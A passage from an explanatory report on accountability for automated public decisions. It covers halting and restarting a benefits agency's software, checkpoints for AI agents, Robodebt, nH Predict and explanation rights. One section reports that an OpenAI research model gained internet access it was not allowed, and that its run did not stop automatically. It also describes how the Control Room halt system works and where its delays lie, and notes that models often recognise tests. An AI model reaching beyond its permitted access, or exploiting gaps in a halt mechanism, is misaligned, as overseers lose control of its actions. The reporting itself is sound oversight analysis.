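Deciding all 20,000 claims by hand at 20 minutes each would take about 6,670 hours a month, or 56 caseworkers at 120 hours each. An agency that bought software to save labour is unlikely to keep that many people in reserve.

Suppose the agency can assemble 14 people: the five reviewers, who have no recommendations to review during a stop, and nine staff from other departments who have had the training. Together they have 1,680 hours in a month, enough for 5,040 claims, or about a quarter of the month's total. About 7,500 claims would be waiting after a two-week stop, and about 15,000 after a month. The agency can reduce the harm in three main ways.

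A *priority queue* puts urgent claims first. If 3,000 of the month's claims come from people who have no income or are about to lose their home, the 14 caseworkers can decide all of those and another 2,040. But if caseworkers spent two minutes sorting each of the 20,000 claims, it would take 667 hours, or 40% of the team's time. The agency would do better to put two or three questions about urgency on the claim form. Some people will exaggerate, and the agency will need a maximum wait so that ordinary claims are not delayed indefinitely.

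*Provisional payment* means paying first and deciding later. If the software's approvals are all correct, about 1,800 of the 20,000 claimants are not entitled to the benefit, so paying everyone would be right about 91% of the time. That share would fall if news spread that the agency had stopped checking, so the agency should still confirm each claimant's identity. It also needs the legal power to pay this way, and it needs to decide in advance how to handle overpayments, because demanding the full amount back later would leave people who claimed honestly with a debt instead of a delay.

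An *older rule-based system* may be able to approve the simplest claims, such as those from people whose documents show an income far below the limit, but the agency should not let it refuse anyone. The old system may contain last year's benefit rates. It may also use the same tax records that caused the stop, which would make it unusable as a fallback.

These measures work best together. Suppose the old rules can safely approve 12,000 claims:

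| Method | Claims a month | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Older rules, approvals only | 12,000 | Rates or data may be out of date |
| Fourteen caseworkers, urgent claims first | 5,040 | Takes staff from other work |
| Provisional payment | 2,960 | Some people get money they are not entitled to |

The 1,800 ineligible claims would now all be among the 8,000 that the old rules did not approve. If they are spread evenly, about 670 of the 2,960 provisional payments would go to ineligible people. At 500 each, the agency would pay out about 333,000 a month in error, or half that at a half rate. Leaders can compare that sum with the wages of the eight or nine extra caseworkers who would make provisional payment unnecessary (2,960 claims take 987 hours). The agency would need more caseworkers if the old rules approved fewer claims than hoped.

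None of this works if the staff have forgotten how to decide a claim. If each of the 14 decided ten claims a month without the software, they would stay in practice, and it would take about 47 hours a month in total. The agency should also switch the software off for an hour occasionally to check whether the stop works and whether anyone can still log in to the old system.

### Restarting

Pressure to restart will grow with the backlog, so the manager who answers for the backlog should not decide alone when to restart. The agency could require a second signature from an official who does not run the system. Both should see evidence that the supplier has found the cause of the fault and that the repaired software gives the right answer on the claims it got wrong.

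The claims decided during the stop are good test material. In two weeks the 14 caseworkers would decide about 2,500 claims without seeing any recommendation. The agency can run the repaired software on the same claims, with no effect on anyone, and have an experienced official examine each one where the software and the caseworker disagree.

Even a sound system can cause trouble if it restarts all at once. OpenAI reported an incident in which a protective mechanism paused some automatic adjustments to one of its services while other software kept queuing them, based on increasingly outdated information. When the pause ended, the adjustments all ran at once and took several of the programs that run its models out of service. At the agency, 7,500 waiting claims would produce about 750 recommended refusals on top of the usual 2,000, and some of the incomes on file would be out of date. The agency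 should update the records first, then release the claims in batches that the reviewers can handle. The Department for Work and Pensions likewise restored its services in phases, and warned that going too fast could create a bigger risk for customers.

### Checkpoints for AI agents

AI agents make this harder because they act in many steps, at machine speed. At the agency, an agent might read a claimant's documents, ask for a missing payslip, correct the record and make the payment. If each claim took eight actions, there would be 160,000 actions a month. Spending 30 seconds approving each one would take 1,333 hours a month, more than twice the time the reviewers have, and they would soon start approving actions without reading them.

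Singapore's government recommends that organisations choose which of an AI agent's actions need human approval. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's January announcement, presents the framework as guidance, so it is not binding. According to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners' summary, *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, organisations should define checkpoints where a human must approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regularly audit whether that oversight still works. Fintech News Singapore gives payments as an example of an irreversible action. Under the framework, organisations should also limit an agent's autonomy from the start and restrict which outside services it can reach.

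At the agency, the agent could read documents freely but would need approval to refuse a claim, delete a record or send data to another department. A mistaken payment is easier to correct than most errors, so the agency might require a person's approval only for payments above a set limit. These checkpoints might not stop the agent from asking 5,000 claimants for a document they have already sent, because no single message would look serious enough to need approval. The agency would therefore still need a way to halt the agent.

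### OpenAI's pause and its central halt

OpenAI found out in September 2026 that it could not reliably halt its own systems. During training, a research model gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that staff were then confused about whether it should have stopped, and ended it by hand about two and a half hours later.

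OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. It had already paused some training for two weeks in August, as *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company used the September pause to attack its own defences, repair the weaknesses it found, and improve its monitoring and shutdown systems before it restarted on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, describes such pauses as part of how the company paces development. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a model must pass a safety review before staff can use it outside research, and again before public release.

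OpenAI's *Control Room* presents a new halt system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. In *Stopped in 35 secs*, Raj (2026) explains how it works. Every research job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks that number with Control Room before it produces any output. Once a person or an automated monitor orders a stop, Control Room refuses all further requests. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the system briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests. The check does not depend on the individual experiment's code, which researchers change often and which may contain mistakes.

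This is a large improvement on two and a half hours. An agent taking one action a second could take 9,000 actions in that time, but only 35 before the new system stopped it. However, CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds don't include the time before the order to stop arrives. In September, it took 18 minutes to raise the alarm and start the review, and much of the remaining delay came from uncertainty about whether to stop. A faster switch does not remove that delay unless the monitor can order the stop itself or staff follow the 30-minute rule. A halt also cannot undo what the agent has already done. OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room or how many of the stops were false alarms.

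If Control Room itself fails, all the research jobs lose access to their models. That is a good safe state for experiments, where a false alarm costs time and money. The benefits agency should not copy it without a fallback, because there an outage would leave claimants waiting. (Both cases leave aside whether a stop could violate rights of the AI system itself.)

### Proposals for outside control

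OpenAI decides for itself when to stop its models. A bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the secretary of homeland security halt a model after certain incidents, but it was still in committee in early September, according to The Next Web (2026).

The British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, wants an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", when the UK leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

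- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The power to stop a system belongs under the first of these, but the announcement does not specify who would hold it or how quickly a stop would have to work, the two points on which OpenAI's September run went wrong.

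Burnham was responding to a letter from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the Institute's warning that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. The Institute also thinks AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but says it is highly uncertain about this. Models often recognise when someone is testing them, which weakens the evidence from tests. The Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

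## Assigning responsibility for an automated decision

Suppose the agency's software misread incomes and recommended 500 wrong refusals in ten working days. The agency has since stopped the software and reopened the resulting refusals. When someone asks who was to blame, everyone involved may have a reasonable answer. The tax authority announced its new format in advance. The supplier built software that read the old format, as its contract required. The data team passed the records on unaltered, and the clerks confirmed refusals for people whose files showed an income far above the limit.

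When many people each handle one step of a decision, nobody knows enough to foresee the harm it might cause, and each can point to someone else whose step was also necessary. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the "problem of many hands" in 1980. Software makes the problem worse, because the people who made the most important choices may work for another company or have left years ago. An organisation has to assign responsibility before anything goes wrong, since afterwards everyone has a reason to understate their own role.

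### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the blame sometimes falls on the person nearest to it, even though that person had limited control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that this person protects the system by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves, but early news coverage focused on human error. Elish accepts that the operators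 made the accident worse, but objects that the blame did not extend beyond them.

Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, and they also criticised Uber's weak supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The case shows that a person who is partly at fault can still receive too much of the blame.

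The EDPS warns organisations against adding a human to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. Some arrangements could do this unintentionally. The Straits Times reports that Amazon has told junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for changes they make with AI. This is sensible if the senior engineers have time to read the changes, but if they don't, the approval mainly provides someone to blame.

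### An accountability chain for the agency

The agency can avoid both outcomes by making one named person responsible for each step in the process and giving that person the power to fix it.

| Link | Who answers | Example of a failure | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to automate | Director | The law does not permit the method | Refuse or end the use of the software |
| Data | Head of records | An income record is in the wrong format | Reject a data feed |
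| Model | Head of digital services | A new version makes more errors | Reject a version and make the supplier repair it |
| Settings | Head of benefits policy | Staff targets reward refusals | Change rules, thresholds and targets |
| Single refusal | Head of claims review | A reviewer has no time to read the payslips | Overturn any refusal and limit workloads |
| Correction of errors | Head of appeals | The agency pays one claimant and ignores others with the same problem | Reopen cases and order payments |

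The supplier must explain the model to the agency under its contract, but someone inside the agency must still answer for accepting it. Staff targets also count as settings, because a target can change how clerks use a recommendation as much as a threshold changes the recommendation.

Clerks must explain what they checked, and they answer for carelessness or bad faith. The head of claims review is responsible if a careful clerk could not have found the error in the time available. Without this division, the clerk whose name is on the refusal would take the blame for errors they could not reasonably have caught.

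The misread incomes involved several failures. The head of records did not act on the tax authority's notice. The head of digital services had accepted software that did not flag incomes that appeared to rise twelvefold overnight. Some clerks may not have checked the payslips. The agency does not have to find a single culprit, and claimants should not have to wait while it looks for one. The head of appeals owes them an answer and their money, whoever was at fault.

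People should remain answerable for what they approved even after they change jobs. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an Australian public inquiry, recommended that the public service commissioner be able to investigate former agency heads and that the law allow disciplinary declarations against former staff.

### What the decision log must hold

A decision log records what a system produced, what the reviewer saw and did, and why. For each recommended refusal, the agency needs:

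- the claim number and the time of every step
- the version of the software and the settings in force that day
- the records the software used, with their source and date
- the recommendation, the reason given for it and the confidence score
- a copy of what the reviewer's screen showed, and a list of the documents the reviewer opened
- the reviewer's name, findings before seeing the recommendation, decision and reason
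- the letter to the claimant
- any appeal, its result and the date of any payment

These entries allow an auditor to check the data, the model, the refusal and its correction. They do not explain why the agency chose to automate or who set the rules, so it also needs a file on the system as a whole. That file should hold:

- the justification for automating, and all the legal advice, including unfavourable advice and drafts
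- the assumptions behind any predicted savings, with the source of the figures
- test results, including the reviewers' catch rate
- every change to the software, the rules or staff targets, with the name of the person who approved it
- fault reports and complaints, with the replies

Several of these items come from the Royal Commission, which recommended that departments document the assumptions behind savings, attach legal advice to proposals that go to cabinet, and record their reasons if they leave legal advice in draft.

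Any change to a log entry should leave a trace. Even an accurate log can show that a clerk opened a payslip, but not that the clerk read it. Managers will also be tempted to use the timings to press clerks to work faster, so the agency should restrict who can see the timings.

### Provider and deployer

The EU's AI Act divides the duties for a high-risk system between two organisations. The provider must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its training data, document and test it, build in automatic logging, and write instructions for its use. The deployer's duties are mostly in Article 26. Like the Act's rules on human oversight, it will apply to software that judges eligibility for benefits from 2 December 2027. The agency will then have to:

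- use the system according to the provider's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need
- ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as the agency controls it
- monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities if it may present a serious risk
- report serious incidents immediately
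- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as the agency controls them
- tell people that it is using a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them
- cooperate with the authorities

Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before they use a high-risk system at work, and public bodies must register their use.

If the supplier's instructions specified monthly incomes and the agency entered annual ones, the agency probably failed in its duty over input data. If the instructions didn't say which period to use, the supplier shares the fault. The agency should therefore ask for a precise description of every input before it signs the contract.

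Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another system for a high-risk use. An agency that bought a general tool for summarising letters and used it to judge eligibility would take on the provider's duties, including testing and documentation, which few agencies have the staff to carry out.

### Robodebt: a warning that never reached the cabinet

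The main failure in Australia's Robodebt scheme was the decision to automate. The Department of Human Services compared the yearly income employers reported to the tax office with the fortnightly income people on benefits declared. If someone did not explain a discrepancy, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period and calculated a debt.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 from July to December, then lost their job and claimed benefits from January to June, correctly declaring no income. Averaging spreads the earnings over the year's 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. The person would appear to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight for six months, and would get a demand to repay part of the benefits. The law based entitlement on the income actually earned in each fortnight, so the calculation was unlawful as well as wrong.

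According to the Royal Commission's account, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), department staff used to review about 20,000 of the most suspicious discrepancies a year, and contacted the person and, if necessary, the employer. Under Robodebt the person had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's own website had advised keeping them for six months. To push people online, officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters. After September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, as many as the cases it had previously reviewed in a year.

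In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. By late January 2017, 76% of those who had gone through the online system, or 99,404 people, had debts based on averaging.

Officials had known about the legal problem from the start. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be lawful. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 mentioned that the scheme would need legislation. The proposal to cabinet the following month did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary.

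In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service told the responsible minister that averaging was producing false debts, and newspapers soon reported a suicide. When the national ombudsman investigated, officials supplied a new legal opinion in favour of averaging and an untrue explanation of why the 2014 advice no longer applied. In April 2017 the ombudsman concluded that the scheme was lawful. It ran until late 2019, shortly after the Solicitor-General advised that it was unlawful.

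By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, as the Federal Court of Australia found in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The judge thought ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they knew it was unlawful.

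The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later examined six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading officials who were preparing the cabinet proposal. It made the same finding against Serena Wilson, of Social Services, for intentionally misleading the ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had approved the scheme's development and later became prime minister. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the commission attributed Morrison's failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments.

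Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution as a result. The commission concluded that there was not enough admissible evidence, partly because prosecutors cannot use key admissions and statements from its investigation. An inquiry can therefore obtain an explanation even when it cannot lead to punishment.

The public has borne the financial consequences. The government refunded the debts and paid A$112 million in a first settlement, including legal costs. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* announces a further A$475 million, which the court approved on 23 June 2026. People who chose a fixed payment should receive it by March 2027, but payments to those who asked for an individual assessment won't start until mid-2028. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion,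 although the welfare package that contained it was supposed to save A$1.7 billion.

The agency's chain of responsibility would have made one person answerable for the scheme's legality, but that would not have been enough, because officials misled their superiors and the ombudsman. The log would have helped only if the ombudsman could read the 2014 advice and the instructions given to the lawyers directly. The agency should therefore give outside auditors direct access to the system file instead of letting its managers choose what to send.

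### nH Predict: a doctor's decision and a manager's target

In the American dispute over nH Predict, responsibility may depend on the program's settings. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, uses nH Predict for patients on Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of public health insurance for older people. The program compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital.

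The news site STAT reported that naviHealth told staff in 2022 to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the estimate, and cut the margin to 1% in 2023. For an estimate of 20 days, 3% is about 14 hours and 1% is about five. If the target applied to an average over many patients, staff could have let one patient stay longer only by discharging another sooner. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a critical account of the case, reports that staff who missed the target risked discipline.

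The same article describes Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, and his estate became the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit in November 2023.

The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, based on the share of appealed denials that the insurer or a judge reversed. They also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and we wouldn't know how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate may be much lower. But the reversals show that the insurer's own process failed to catch clear mistakes.

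UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to decide coverage, and the court has not ruled on this. The judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but allowed claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to proceed. UnitedHealth's policy documents stated that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The plaintiffs argue that customers overpaid for insurance that did not provide decisions made by these professionals. An organisation that advertises human review may therefore owe its customers money if the review isn't real.

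In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) set out which records UnitedHealth must hand over. They include documents on:

- how the company designed nH Predict, and whether it meant the program to replace physicians' judgement
- the savings it expected on care after hospital
- the performance reviews, pay and discipline of the staff who recommend how much care to cover
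- the work of its internal AI review board, and the names of the members

The company does not have to disclose the source code. The court evidently considered the incentives more relevant than the program's inner workings to judging who was responsible, and the agency's log should reflect that. Some of the records go back to January 2017, so an organisation that deleted its logs after the AI Act's six-month minimum could not answer questions like these. The company also told the court that thousands of current and former employees had been involved in decisions to issue notices ending coverage, a large-scale example of the problem of many hands.

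*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), filed in August, opposes UnitedHealth's late attempt to argue that the plaintiffs cannot challenge premiums filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent all affected customers. Under the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the case is expected to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, four years after it began.

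### Who pays for the harm

Courts have so far mostly applied existing rules about businesses and their agents to automated decisions. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for a trip after a grandmother's death. The chatbot wrongly replied that customers could claim the reduction after buying a full-price ticket. When Moffatt tried to claim it, the airline in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The ruling does not bind other courts, but it follows the ordinary principle that a business is responsible for what it tells customers. Making an AI system itself liable would require a change in the law.

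The defendant in *Mobley v. Workday* is a provider, whereas Air Canada was a deployer. Derek Mobley applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software, and alleges that its screening discriminates by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the task of rejecting candidates to it. In May 2025 the judge allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. If the agency theory succeeds, providers could be liable for discriminatory screening even though they are not the employers, and the employers could also be liable.

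The EU's new Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses.

The directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, but the directive does not cover discrimination or lost income alone. A claimant who went a month without benefits would usually have to use another route, such as appealing for the arrears or, if the agency misused personal data, claiming compensation under the GDPR. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm from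 AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

The agency should pay the claimant first and then recover the cost from its supplier if the supplier was at fault. It can reliably recover the cost only if the contract specifies who pays for which kind of error and gives the agency access to the evidence.

### Whether naming an official is enough

Many accountability rules depend on naming a responsible person. Since 2016, British banks have had to set out senior managers' responsibilities in writing, and regulators can penalise a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. These rules are attractive because people who will have to explain a system later have a reason to ask difficult questions before they approve it.

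Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that a person who reviews a system's outputs often arrives after other people have chosen what the system should optimise, which data it uses and how it trades one aim against another. The reviewer sees the results but cannot change those choices. Santoro uses the term "oversight fallacy" for attaching accountability to the visible result when the real authority lies in the design.

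Santoro imagines a city that lets one AI platform coordinate its services and set its own intermediate aims. Investment shifts towards successful neighbourhoods. Police patrol areas with more recorded incidents, and so record still more there. Each step follows from the city's stated aims, but no official can fully explain how the platform balanced them. Santoro proposes that the authorities set rules before deployment for what a system may optimise, what data it may use, when it may act alone, and when someone must retrain or pause it. Suppliers would have to show that they met these rules before winning a contract.

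Robodebt supports much of this. A compliance officer who checked the arithmetic on every notice would have approved thousands of unlawful debts, because the error was in the method. But design does not fully determine how staff act. Santoro cites the child-welfare software in Allegheny County as an example of delegated judgement, yet hotline staff there often resisted scores that a technical fault had made wrong.

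The objection is also much stronger against naming the last reviewer than against naming the people who make the earlier choices. Somebody has to set Santoro's limits, and that person can answer for them. If a system adapts so much that nobody can explain its trade-offs, the director can still answer for having approved it.

Naming a responsible person does little unless that person has the power to act and receives honest information. Ministers and department heads had publicly known responsibilities for Australia's Robodebt scheme, but this did not stop it. Resignations may not repair much of the harm either. The Dutch cabinet resigned in 2021 over false fraud accusations against parents who received childcare benefits, and many of those parents then waited years for compensation.

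UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports that Australian assessors enter an older person's details into a tool that recommends a level of home care, but cannot change the result even if they consider it clinically wrong. An assessor may be the only official the family meets. Since July 2026 assessors have been able to refer errors to the health department, but the ombudsman doubts this is enough and wants the law to let assessors correct the results themselves.

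## Giving the affected person notice, reasons and a human review

Suppose the invented agency's software matches a claimant called Maria to the record of a better-paid woman with the same name. Maria earns 1,100 a month, below the income limit of 1,500, but the record shows 2,900, so the software refuses her claim and a hurried clerk confirms the refusal. Maria has payslips that would prove the mistake. She has to learn what went wrong and reach someone who can change the result before her money runs out.

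### Learning that software was involved

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions made from 1 January 2027, although a court order in a pending lawsuit delays its enforcement. It requires organisations to give the affected person two notices. The first must come before the organisation uses the software, and a prominent link near the application form is enough. The second is due within 30 days of a decision against the person. It must describe the decision and the software's part in it in plain language, and explain how to get more information, correct data and ask for a review.

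The law applies even if a human makes the final decision, as long as the software's output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. It covers jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education and public benefits, with exemptions for many insurers and health providers. But it places these duties on "a person doing business in Colorado", so it is unclear whether a state benefits office has to comply. It also excludes fraud prevention, so someone whose claim stops because of a fraud flag may not get a notice.

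If a Colorado lender refused Maria on 1 March, its notice could arrive on 31 March, the day before her rent is due. Her agency should put everything in the refusal letter rather than send a later notice.

California's rules apply to fewer decisions. The state's privacy regulator, the CPPA (2026), defines automated decision-making technology as software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The rules bind businesses but not government bodies. CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) gives 1 January 2027 as the compliance date. According to the National Law Review, businesses must give notice when they collect the data or earlier. The notice must explain the software's purpose, how it affects the decision, and the right to opt out or appeal.

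The CPPA confirmed in its reply to public comments that these duties apply only to significant decisions made without human involvement. If a loan officer properly reviews every score, a refused applicant in California therefore gets no notice, although one in Colorado would. California's rule gives businesses a reason to provide real review, but the bank judges for itself whether its review qualifies, and an applicant who hears nothing cannot easily challenge that judgement.

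### Reasons that Maria can check

A notice that reads "The March tax record shows that you earn 2,900 a month, and the limit is 1,500" would let Maria spot the error immediately, whereas "Your income does not meet our criteria" would leave her guessing.

The main European ruling on such explanations is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told CK only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", though the information it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good.

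The court held that Article 15 of the GDPR, which gives people access to their data, includes a right to an explanation of a solely automated decision. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data the software used and how. This applies even when the process is complex. Neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people could not use either to contest the result.

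The court suggested telling the person how different data would have changed the outcome. Maria's agency could write, "We would have approved your claim if your income had been below 1,500." This is easy to understand, but Maria also needs to know that the agency thinks she earns 2,900 and where it got that figure. Otherwise, she might conclude that the limit is lower than she thought. Such a statement also cannot show whether the limit itself is lawful.

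Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a fuller explanation would reveal a trade secret. The court ruled that a company with this concern must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law may not automatically deny access because a trade secret is involved. Colorado lets an organisation decide for itself to withhold trade secrets, as long as it tells the consumer it has done so.

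CK's case also shows how long it can take to enforce a right to reasons. An Austrian court found in her favour in October 2019, but the Vienna authorities refused to enforce the decision, even though the company had provided no further information. The European ruling came more than five years later and sent the case back to Vienna.

If a clerk genuinely reviewed Maria's refusal, it may not count as solely automated, and the right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* may not apply. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system, and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful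 to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It also applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 matters only when the GDPR gives no right to an explanation.

It is unclear whether Maria could use Article 86 yet. Under the amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026. The main duties for high-risk systems are postponed until December 2027, but Article 86 is in a different chapter and is not on the list of postponed provisions. On a literal reading, the right already exists. A deployer could reply that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are also postponed, so no system counts as high-risk yet. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms both dates but does not resolve this problem. An agency can explain its refusals properly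 before the question is settled.

### Correcting the record

In Colorado, a consumer can correct inaccurate personal data after an adverse decision, but the law does not require an organisation to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". This exclusion would not affect Maria, because her income is a fact. If the software had instead rated her as a high risk for hiding income, she could correct the data behind the score but could not demand a different score. This limit is defensible, because nobody can look up the right answer to a prediction. But a score calculated from wrong data is unreliable, so the organisation should recalculate it after any correction.

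Even an accepted correction may not help. The agency might correct Maria's income but leave the refusal in place because a different department handles appeals. It might also fix its own copy while the faulty match stays in the system, so the stranger's income reappears in her file the following month. A correction should therefore automatically reopen any decision that relied on the old data, and the agency should send the correction to whoever supplied the record.

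The agency should also do some of the checking itself. Under Robodebt, the department made people look for payslips from years earlier, though it could have asked their employers. Maria should only have to say that the income is not hers. The agency can then compare the date of birth on the tax record with the one on her claim.

### Reaching someone who can change the result

A review after the refusal is useful only if the reviewer does more than read the first clerk's note. Colorado defines "meaningful human review" in some detail. The reviewer must:

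- have authority to approve, modify or override the decision
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- have training for the task
- not default to the system's output
- know enough about the output's purpose, limits, inputs and main factors to understand it

"Primary evidence" is the most valuable phrase in this definition, because it means the reviewer looks at Maria's payslips instead of the software's summary of them. But the organisation owes her a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a term the law does not define. A lender with 50,000 refusals a year might claim that it cannot afford to review them, although the same volume makes its errors dangerous. The law also sets no deadline for finishing a review. The attorney general must adopt rules on these rights by January 2027, and those rules may settle both points.

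California applies a similar test at two stages. Before a decision, a reviewer counts as human involvement only if they know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. If the reviewer meets these conditions, the software falls outside the rules. Otherwise, the consumer can normally opt out, and the business must then decide without the software.

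Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision Making Under the Microscope* explains that a business does not have to offer the opt-out if it provides an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The reviewer must also consider whatever the consumer submits in support of the appeal, according to the rule text reproduced in myctrl.tools' *7221(b)(1)(A)*. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) also describes narrower exceptions for some hiring and employment decisions.

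An appeal is probably more useful to most applicants than an opt-out. When they fill in a form, they do not yet know that the software will make a mistake, and they may worry that opting out will cause delay or suspicion. Once they have a refusal letter, they know what to dispute. But an opt-out can prevent harm that an appeal comes too late to undo, such as losing a flat to another tenant.

| Rule | When it applies | What the person can get | Main weakness |
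|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Software materially influences a decision | Notice, correction and human review | Review only if "commercially reasonable" |
| California | A business decides without real human involvement | Notice, access, and an opt-out or appeal | Excludes government bodies |
| *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | A solely automated decision under the GDPR | An explanation that helps the person contest the result | Can take years to enforce |
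| Article 86 | A decision based on a high-risk AI system's output | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Gives no right to a review |

The GDPR's right to human intervention may not help Maria. It does not automatically cover automated decisions that are authorised by a specific law, and a benefits agency would normally rely on such a law. She would have to check that law's own safeguards to find out whether she can demand a human review.

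### What became of the US Blueprint

In October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy proposed similar protections for the whole United States in the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. One of its five principles was notice and explanation. Another was access to a human alternative who could consider and remedy problems. The other three concerned safety, discrimination and privacy. The Blueprint was a white paper and gave nobody a right they could enforce in court.

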